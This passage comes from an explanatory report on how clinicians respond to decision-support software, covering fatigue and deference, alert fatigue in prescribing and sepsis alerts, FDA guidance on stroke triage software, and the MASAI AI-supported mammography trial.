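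The result also may not apply to a radiologist in the eleventh hour of a shift, who is in a different state from one half an hour into a batch. The improvement held for batches of up to 60 cases, and Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that the team later analysed longer sessions and different times of day. According to NIHR Evidence, the findings apply only to programmes with two separate readers, which are rare in the United States.

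### Colonoscopy later in the day

The best data on whole working days with and without an aid come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The aid is software that marks suspected growths on the live video. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

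Two studies that split the day into earlier and later examinations disagree almost completely.

| Adenoma detection rate | Early, no AI | Late, no AI | Early, with AI | Late, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Montreal study | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |

In *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, doctors working alone found far fewer adenomas in the later examinations of each half-day, while those with AI did about as well late as early. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* reports that the data came from 1,780 patients in two randomised trials. Some patients were examined with software that monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the camera, either alone or together with the detection software. A speed monitor could help a tired doctor who tends to rush, without the doctor relying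 on advice about what is an adenoma.

The Montreal study, a conference abstract titled *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION*, covers 1,700 routine examinations at one hospital. Doctors working without the software did as well in their fourth to seventh examinations of the day as in their first three. Doctors using it started ten points higher but lost the whole advantage in the later examinations. The title attributes this decline to alert fatigue, but the figures given measure adenomas found, not how doctors responded to alerts.

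A third study, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, falls between them. In this quasi-randomised trial at several centres, the software raised detection by 11.0% before noon and 15.6% after noon, so the benefit at least did not disappear in the afternoon. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, a small study with two endoscopists, found no significant gain at either time of day. The paper mentions reports of better detection in the afternoon, which may depend on whether the doctor has worked all day or has only just started.

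Time of day is a poor stand-in for tiredness. In these comparisons, it may also be linked to differences in the patients or in how well they had prepared for the examination. The fall from 13.7% to 5.7% is large enough to take seriously, but the Montreal doctors, whose unaided detection rate started about three times as high, showed no decline.

None of these studies measured deference, but the Montreal figures allow a guess. Tired doctors using the software had about the same detection rate as colleagues without it, at 39.9% and 40.9%, which looks more like doctors ignoring the software than following it too closely. If they had trusted it to find everything and stopped searching for themselves, their rate could have fallen below their colleagues'. But the rates could also match if the software found extra adenomas while the doctors missed others because they were searching less. To tell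 which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare what the software marked in the videos with what the doctor did.

### After a night without sleep

Researchers outside medicine have studied deference in tired people more directly. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin had 32 engineering students run a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. When something broke, an aid named the fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before ordering a repair. They also had two small side tasks.

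The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. The sleepy students had also looked at more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis (97%, compared with 92% by day) and spent about three seconds longer checking them.

The students seem to have known that they were impaired and taken more care over the most important task, although the researchers had thought that tired people might save effort by checking less. This extra care slowed their responses on one of the side tasks. In a hospital, a side task in one patient's care may be the main concern for another patient. Once the researchers took the aid away, students whose aid had also carried out the repair were slower by night than by day, so the protection against fatigue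 depended partly on having the aid.

The result is based on one wrong diagnosis per student and on groups of 16. The students had a fairly light workload and may have used checking to stay awake. The result may not apply to a junior doctor at the same hour, who might have nine patients waiting.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues followed this up with people who had slept. They compared sessions at 5 a.m., when the body clock is near its lowest point, with sessions at 5 p.m. The early group again monitored the system more. They also made more checks when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis than when it gave correct ones, while the afternoon group treated the wrong diagnosis like the others.

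The extra checking did not help much. On average, 17% of repair attempts were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right, and the time of day made no significant difference. Similarly, the prescribing students opened the right page but missed the information they needed.

Performance did fall on one simple task in a second simulation, where participants had to notice a red warning light while doing three other things. They caught it 85% of the time at 5 in the afternoon and 64% at 5 in the morning, but the drop appeared only when a parallel steering task was at its hardest. Clegg and colleagues suggest that interesting and demanding work rouses tired people enough to compensate, while dull monitoring does not. Fatigue and divided attention may therefore do more damage together than either does alone, which is a problem for hospitals because night-shift staff usually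 face both.

### Does tiredness make clinicians defer more?

There is reasonable evidence that tiredness makes unaided reading worse, though not all studies find this. Besides its own data, *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which radiologists made more omission errors and raised more false alarms later in the day, and laboratory staff found fewer abnormal cells. The English screening trial is the strongest evidence against a decline, but only for short sessions.

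Some papers claim that tiredness makes clinicians defer more to an aid, but no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how tired and rested clinicians respond to the same wrong advice. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists fatigue among the things that make complacency worse. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in a conceptual review that exhausted and understaffed clinicians are bound to find mental shortcuts attractive. That is a sensible expectation, but the Berlin researchers had considered it too, and their sleep-deprived students did the opposite.

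In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is well. They expect it to be stronger when the clinician trusts the system and has a heavy workload, and present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They add that hospital records would be unlikely to reveal it, because when a doctor misses a disease that the software also missed, the incident report shows only the doctor's oversight.

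An aid can gain influence over a tired doctor even if she trusts it no more than before. Suppose the software misses ten cancers, and a rested radiologist finds six of them while a tired one finds four. The software's misses then go uncorrected in six cases instead of four. As with the pathologists under the countdown, some extra reliance might be justified if fatigue has made her own reading less accurate.

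A test would therefore need unaided readings as well as aided ones. The same radiologists could read matched sets of films when rested and at the end of a night shift, with and without software whose errors the researchers know. If tiredness lowered their detection of the cancers the software misses by the same amount whether or not they had its advice, tiredness would be making them worse readers. Only a larger drop with the software would show that they had also become more deferential to it.

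## Alert volume and the habit of overriding

The students in the prescribing experiment acted on most of the alerts they saw, including false ones, but clinicians at work tend to override them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) summarises research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), researchers watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts. Most of this research concerns medicines and preventive care, but warnings about a possible diagnosis appear among the same pop-ups in the same record systems.

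### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but Ancker and colleagues point out that people use the term for two different mechanisms. One is cognitive overload, in which a clinician receives more information than she has the time or attention to sort, and useless alerts make this worse. The other is desensitisation, in which she responds less to an alert the more often she has seen it, even when her workload is light.

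If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more patients, more complicated patients, or more alerts per visit. A new alert could stay effective for years if the load stayed the same. If desensitisation is the cause, clinicians should respond most to a new alert soon after it is introduced, then less over time. Removing useless alerts or reducing the workload would help with overload, while desensitisation would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

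### A million reminders in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records held about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. That rate had little room to fall further, so the reminders give the clearer results.

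For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely, in relative terms, to accept any given one. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per visit would accept about 14% when she gets four. The number she accepts per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56, so the fourth reminder would slightly reduce the total care that the reminders prompt.

Ancker and colleagues found that each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated alerts also went with a 10% fall in the acceptance of reminders. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year, which was true of about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9%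 and 58%.

These results fit the overload explanation, but they come from comparing clinicians, and ignoring reminders could itself increase how many a clinician receives. An ignored reminder may well come back at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who ignore reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the number of reminders had no effect on anyone's behaviour. The overload explanation also does not fit the finding that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients differed in some way the records did not capture.

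Ancker and colleagues found little support for desensitisation. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, and one of them, a flu-vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a fall. They suspect the fall occurred because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are few, and the paper cites a randomised study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

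### What a yearly count leaves out

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference to their acceptance of reminders. A yearly total is a poor measure of how busy someone is, so this result doesn't show that busy clinicians heed reminders as well as others do.

A clinician's yearly visit count doesn't show how much time they have for each patient. A doctor who sees 12 patients a day on five days a week has 60 visits, while one who sees 25 a day on two days has 50. If their days are equally long, the second doctor has less than half as much time for each patient, despite having fewer visits a week. The median clinician in Ancker's study had 1,357 visits a year, or about six per working day for someone working full-time. Many of the clinicians were therefore probably part-time or had other duties, and the yearly count would mostly reflect how many hours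 they worked there.

A yearly average also can't show whether the same clinician responds differently in a quiet clinic than in one that is running an hour late. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking, so their findings on alert numbers provide very little evidence about the effect of haste.

### Three months of alerts

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, measured exposure to alerts more finely. At a Los Angeles health system, an alert appeared in the record when a patient's answers to a questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. It did not interrupt the physician, who could ignore it or use it to add a diagnosis, open guidance or record what they had done. For each of 55,649 visits to 418 physicians, the researchers counted the other alerts in that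 visit and all the alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days, leaving out medication alerts.

The odds of a response were 62% lower when the physician had seen more than 720 alerts in those 90 days than when the physician had seen fewer than 125. However, physicians with 125 to 333 recent alerts responded slightly more often than those with fewer. Competing alerts in the same visit reduced responses only among physicians in the middle of the range. Physicians with few recent alerts may still have had enough attention for several at once, while those with the most may have stopped looking at alerts.

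In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The monthly response rate, which had been between 50% and 60% in the first part of the study, then declined over many months. Overload alone should have lowered the rate as soon as the extra alerts arrived. A slow decline looks more like desensitisation, though to alerts in general rather than to one in particular. Ancker's test could easily have missed this, because responses to a new reminder don't peak early if clinicians already ignore most reminders.

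The main result held when Murad and colleagues adjusted for fixed differences between physicians, so it is probably not explained only by some physicians both seeing many alerts and disliking them. But the count of recent alerts rises with the number of patients a physician sees, so it also partly measures workload. The researchers also don't list the date among their adjustments, so anything else that made physicians less responsive after mid-2019 could have contributed.

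### When overriding is right

Overriding an alert can be the right decision, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant to the patient. AHRQ PSNet (2019) summarises a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings, in which clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings for inpatients and 77% of those for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 medication alerts in outpatient care. Clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, including 78% of recommendations about patients with poor kidney function and 77% of allergy warnings. Reviewers who examined a sample of the overrides judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that tracked only override rates would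 miss this difference.

Even the clinicians who override alerts most often are frequently right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary-care providers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of their sampled overrides appropriate. The other overrides put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

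A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that anyone read the alerts. If 96% of a hospital's allergy warnings are safe to ignore, a doctor who closes every one unread will be right 96% of the time. To find out whether clinicians are reading the alerts, researchers have to check whether clinicians accept valid alerts more often than invalid ones. This requires judging whether the accepted alerts were valid, as well as the overridden ones.

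### Measuring alert fatigue

Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for definitions of alert fatigue precise enough to tell whether it was present. They found only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. This definition is circular, because any cut in alerts counts as a cut in fatigue, even if clinicians treat the remaining alerts as before. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

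Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. Murad's study comes fairly close to meeting this definition, with a stable early period and then a long decline in responses. But it counted any click inside the alert as a response, and nobody judged whether the physicians who ignored the alert had good reason to.

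The proposed measure would also miss clinicians who never took the alerts seriously. Some participants in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they did not rely on them. Their responses to alerts would show no decline, although the alerts had no influence on their work.

### Sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and triggers an alert when the score is above a threshold the hospital chooses. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The area under the curve (AUC)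 was 0.63, which means the model had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments, cites earlier inpatient results in which the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) of 12%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of those hospitalisations, or about 70 in every 1,000. The model would flag about 23 of those 70 patients and miss 47, and it would also flag about 170 patients without sepsis. This is consistent with a MedCity News (2021) report that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of hospitalised patients. The model also found few cases of sepsis that clinicians had missed. Staff could dismiss the 23 correct alerts along with the false ones,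 or take the absence of an alert as reassurance about the 47 patients it missed.

Those results describe the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released a second version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. By August 2025, 95 organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston.

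| | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 2021 study | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Tufts | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. The table also counts each patient once, whereas the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and may keep flagging the same person. At Tufts, researchers found six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. If a nurse spent two minutes on each alert, finding one true case would take about 14 minutes by the first count and 50 by the second.

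Some of those alerts would be worth reading. At the four health systems, when the second version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the first relevant test or antibiotic. The true advantage may be smaller, because the study's definition of sepsis required clinicians to order antibiotics and a culture. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition, and the alert would then be counted as correct.

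The lack of an alert can also mislead clinicians. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. The model cannot score such patients reliably, so the lack of an alert is not evidence that their risk is low.

Neither 2026 study measured how clinicians responded to the alerts, and at Tufts clinicians never saw them because the model ran silently. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a hospital clinician said of a sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." This is one clinician's impression, but anyone who shares it has little reason to open the next alert.

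### Removing, tailoring and ranking alerts

The simplest way to improve alerts is to remove the useless ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The pharmacists may not have changed their behaviour. If they accepted 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50, which is an override rate of 86%. Removing the 50 still saves them time, but the lower rate doesn't show that they read the rest more carefully.

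Tailoring means fitting alerts to the patient or to the person who receives them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied practices that had screened their drug-interaction alerts to reduce the number of unimportant ones. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts. Clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, but the two groups used different systems and saw different patients, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to screening.

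Some evidence also supports tailoring alerts by profession. Nurse practitioners in Ancker's study were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, possibly because they had less training in pharmacology and found the warnings more informative. A 2019 review by Hussain and colleagues, one of the 22 that Ray and colleagues examined, concluded that tailoring by role may reduce fatigue. But the only measures Ray and colleagues list for that review are acceptance and override rates, which can't show whether clinicians made better decisions.

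Tiering ranks alerts by severity, so only the serious ones interrupt clinicians. Those interviewed in the *Qualitative Study* liked this approach. They would tolerate false positives when the danger was serious, and accept a prominent alert that required a response. Their approval makes tiering easier to introduce, but it doesn't show that tiering would help them catch more of the serious problems.

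Ancker and colleagues suggest removing repeat alerts for the same patient. Their data support this, but they did not test it. The evidence for sepsis alerts is discouraging. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after the first. There were far fewer alerts, but most were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

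The researchers think early false alerts were blocking later useful ones. Suppose a patient triggers an alert two hours after admission and develops sepsis nine hours after that. The first alert counts as false because sepsis did not follow within eight hours, and further alerts are muted until an hour before onset. A nurse who took the first alert seriously might still be watching the patient closely, but one who closed it unread would get at most an hour's warning from the next. The simulation could not distinguish these cases. The researchers also used a version of the model that Tufts had not adjusted to its own patients.

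The loss also shows why a rule that suits one alert may not suit another. A second reminder about the same overdue vaccination usually gives a clinician no new information, but a second sepsis alert may reflect a blood result that arrived in the past hour. A hospital could mute sepsis alerts but let one through if the patient's score rose sharply, though it would need to test whether that brought back too many false alarms.

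### Does least effort explain both failures?

A radiologist who accepts an unmarked film as normal and a nurse who closes a sepsis alert unread may both be doing what takes the least effort, although one accepts the software's output and the other dismisses it. It is easiest to leave the result alone when the software has filled in a report or raised no warning, and to close a pop-up when it blocks the screen. A busy clinician would be especially likely to do either.

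Some evidence fits this explanation. The prescribing students checked less when they had alert software, and those who missed dangerous medicines had lower mental load. Ancker and colleagues describe a simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians under time constraints mishandled some alerts by acting automatically, without conscious attention. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue*, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

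However, least effort alone can't explain Murad's results. The depression alert did not interrupt, so ignoring it took no effort, yet at first physicians responded to it in more than half of visits. They responded less as they saw more alerts, although ignoring it was no easier than before. Nurse practitioners and physicians in Ancker's study also accepted drug warnings at very different rates, despite using the same software. It is harder to tell why the prescribing students usually left out the safe medicine after a false alert. They may have trusted the software, or found leaving the medicine out less work than looking it up.

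A better explanation includes what the clinician expects to gain. Reading an alert is worthwhile if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the alert reveals something she didn't know, b is the benefit of finding it out, and c is the cost of the time it takes. Useless alerts lower her estimate of p, and a queue of patients raises c. Both make her more likely to close the alert. The same rule applies to searching an unflagged film, where p was 1.2% in the earlier example with 1,000 patients. A heavier workload should therefore make the same clinician both dismiss more alerts and check fewer silent results.

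Better software would affect the two failures differently. If its alerts were more often right, they would be more worth reading. But if it also missed fewer patients, clinicians who searched the unflagged cases would find disease less often and have less reason to keep searching. After improving its software, a hospital could then find that its clinicians dismissed fewer alerts but also caught a smaller share of the cases the software missed.

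The claim about workload remains largely untested, because none of these studies followed both behaviours in the same clinicians as their workload changed. An experiment could show clinicians the same advice either as a prefilled answer or as an interrupting alert, with more or less time per case. If the explanation is right, time pressure should make them follow the prefilled answer more often and the alert less often, whether or not the advice is correct. If the researchers then made the alert easy to accept but required a typed reason to close it, clinicians in a hurry should follow more wrong alerts. Hospital rules that forbid or discourage overrides could have the same effect.

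## Sorted worklists and throughput targets

Triage software can influence clinical decisions without giving a diagnosis, because it affects which scans clinicians read first. Some screening programmes now also use AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each image. Staffing levels and hospital rules affect whether clinicians have the time or permission to disagree with the software.

### The FDA's letter on stroke software

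Triage software for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke, only prioritises scans, as other triage software does. A physician is still supposed to interpret the unflagged ones. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, an April 2022 letter to health care providers, the FDA wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know this.

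The agency warned that an unflagged scan may still show a blocked artery, and that some products are not designed to assess every artery in the brain. A doctor who treats a missing flag as a negative result could therefore miss a stroke in an artery the software does not assess. The agency said such misuse could lead to injury or death.

The letter doesn't state how many providers had misunderstood the software, what they had done, or whether any patient was harmed. It also doesn't establish workload as the cause. The FDA suggested that providers might be unaware of the intended use, and a reminder is a sensible remedy for that. But if doctors knew the rule and had no time to open the unflagged scans, a letter would change little. Three years later, *Automated vessel occlusion software in acute ischemic stroke* (2025), a review for stroke specialists, reported that good information on actual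 use was still scarce.

Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist interviewed for Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time constraints. He said neurologists and surgeons know the brain's arteries well but may not examine CT images as closely as the images they take in the operating suite. They may also be trying to trace tiny branching vessels on a smartphone in a bright room. Bansal was giving his opinion on how misuse could arise and didn't report a case of it.

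Bansal also said he values the software because it helps him know which scan to open next when he may have 40 urgent ones on his list at once.

### How many blockages the software flags

In July 2023, the FDA added a study by Kunst and colleagues (2023) to its letter. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* tested two cleared products, one at each of two stroke centres, on the scans of consecutive patients with suspected stroke, and compared the software's output with the original radiology reports.

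| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 | 20 |
| Sensitivity reported by the manufacturer | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity for the internal carotid artery and first segment of the middle cerebral artery | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity with the next segments of the middle cerebral artery included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity for all the proximal segments studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

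The product at hospital B did better than its manufacturer's figure on the arteries in the fourth row. Both products did much worse when the researchers also counted blockages in other large arteries, missing about four in ten of all the blockages and a larger share of those in the added arteries. The software may not have been designed to assess some of those arteries, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that it malfunctioned. But a clinician who takes the absence of a flag as a general all-clear is relying on the software for those arteries too.

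Other evaluations found a similar pattern. In *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), one product detected 93% of blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery and 49% in the second.

The software produced no result for 11% of the scans at hospital A. This is a separate danger, because a stroke doctor waiting for a notification on her phone may not be able to tell a missing result from a negative one.

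The study by Kunst and colleagues used hospital records, so a blockage that both the radiologist and the software missed was counted as a correct negative. The software's true sensitivity may therefore be lower than reported. The study also measured only the software, so it shows how dangerous it would be to rely on a missing flag, but not whether anyone did.

Suppose 15 of 100 patients with suspected stroke have a blocked large artery, and the software flags 60% of those 15 and 8% of the other 85. About 84 patients would be unflagged, and six of them, or about one in 14, would have a blockage. Searching unflagged scans is much more worthwhile here than in the earlier signal-detection example, where about one unflagged patient in 82 had the disease.

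### What sorting does to the scans left behind

Even if a radiologist reads every scan carefully, sorting affects how long each patient waits. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for this. Suppose scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them. Write u for the share of her time that reading takes up, f for the share that flagged scans take up, and r for the average time a newly arrived scan waits for her to finish the one she is on. The average waits are

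without sorting = r / (1 − u)

flagged = r / (1 − f)

unflagged = r / ((1 − f)(1 − u))

If a reading takes five minutes on average, with the usual random variation, r is five minutes times u. The table shows average waits in minutes when the software flags a fifth of the scans.

| | Radiologist busy 50% of the time | Radiologist busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without sorting | 5.0 | 45 |
| Flagged scan | 2.8 | 5.5 |
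| Unflagged scan | 5.6 | 55 |

Sorting hardly matters on the quiet shift. When the shift is busy, a patient whose blockage the software missed waits 10 minutes longer than she would have without the software, and about 50 minutes longer than a flagged patient, while her brain tissue dies. The software's output alone put her behind the others, without anyone judging that she could wait.

Sorting is still better for stroke patients as a group. If the software flags six of ten blocked arteries, six patients each wait about 40 minutes less and four each wait about 10 minutes more. False alarms reduce the benefit. The review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports false-positive notifications in up to 20–30% of cases in routine use. If false alarms raised the flagged share of scans in the example from a fifth to 30%, the average unflagged patient on the busy shift would wait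 about 62 minutes. The real differences are probably smaller, because hospitals usually rush suspected strokes ahead of other scans with or without software.

Evidence on whether the software speeds up treatment is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* cites a cluster-randomised trial, which randomised hospitals rather than individual patients, that linked automated detection to shorter treatment delays. *CATalyze-AI* compared stroke care before and after hospitals introduced such software and found that decisions to transfer patients were no faster. The hospitals also did more blood vessel scans in the later period, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate.

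### One reader or two

Most organised breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, described earlier, compared this practice with AI-supported screening to test whether software could select which mammograms need a second reader. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

Both groups had the same examination. In the AI group, the software then gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

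*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. If 90 women in 100 have one reading and ten have two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial reported a reduction of 44%, so nearly all of it came from removing the second reader.

Older data supported the idea. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Balta and colleagues that used a score from 1 to 10. Single reading for scores of 1 to 7 would have cut the workload by 32.6% without missing any of the cancers that screening had found. But a reanalysis of old readings can't show how radiologists behave when they know they are the only reader, which is one reason the randomised trial matters.

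Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
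|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new arrangement was not much worse, which they defined as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement narrowly met that standard.

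With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55 that were diagnosed later, a sensitivity of 80.5% (6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55). Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Radiologists may have found them usefully early, or some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

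Even so, the MASAI result is impressive, given how many cancers a second reader normally adds. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that in Norway's screening programme, 23% of the cancers found by screening had been marked by only one of the two radiologists. If each reader is equally likely to be the one who marks such a cancer, dropping one reader would lose about 11% or 12% of detected cancers. In MASAI, the software's marks and the second reading of high-risk mammograms more than made up for any such loss.

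### Did the score make the decision?

In MASAI, the software's score determined how many radiologists read each woman's mammogram. A woman with a low score got one reader instead of the two she would have had in a standard double-reading programme. The score did not determine the diagnosis, because every woman still had at least one radiologist who could recall her for tests. That radiologist could still find a cancer with a low score, but there was no second reader to look for it, and the software was probably less likely to have marked it.

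This arrangement is much easier to defend than using stroke software to rule out a blockage. The Swedish researchers announced in advance what the score would control, tested the software and the radiologists together, and followed the women for long enough to count cancers that both had missed. The FDA's rules for triage software require evidence that it prioritises scans effectively, but that evidence reveals little about what happens when a hospital treats unflagged scans as normal.

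Even if the average result is good, a woman whose cancer got a low score might have done better with two readers. But double reading also misses cancers, and the trial suggests that it misses more. A programme can't know in advance which women would be worse off after the change, so it seems reasonable to choose the arrangement that finds more cancers without increasing interval cancers or false positives, provided it keeps counting the cancers it misses.

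A programme can also use AI without removing a reader. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, also described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it, so the software could only add checks. Because this arrangement keeps both readings and adds cases to the meeting, it doesn't help much with a shortage of radiologists.

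MASAI's results apply to the conditions tested in the trial. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast-imaging specialist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with readers of moderate to high experience. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, and the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Lund University that adopting it mostly requires connecting the software to existing systems. A region could do that and still give its single reader a different amount of time for each mammogram than readers had in the trial.

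### How a staffing plan removes the time to disagree

MASAI measured workload in readings, not minutes, and its saving came from needing fewer of them. Software doesn't necessarily make each reading faster. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy but reading times stayed about the same, at 146 and 149 seconds. A department that expects each radiologist to finish more cases per hour needs each reading to take less time, and it may achieve that by discouraging radiologists from disagreeing with the software.

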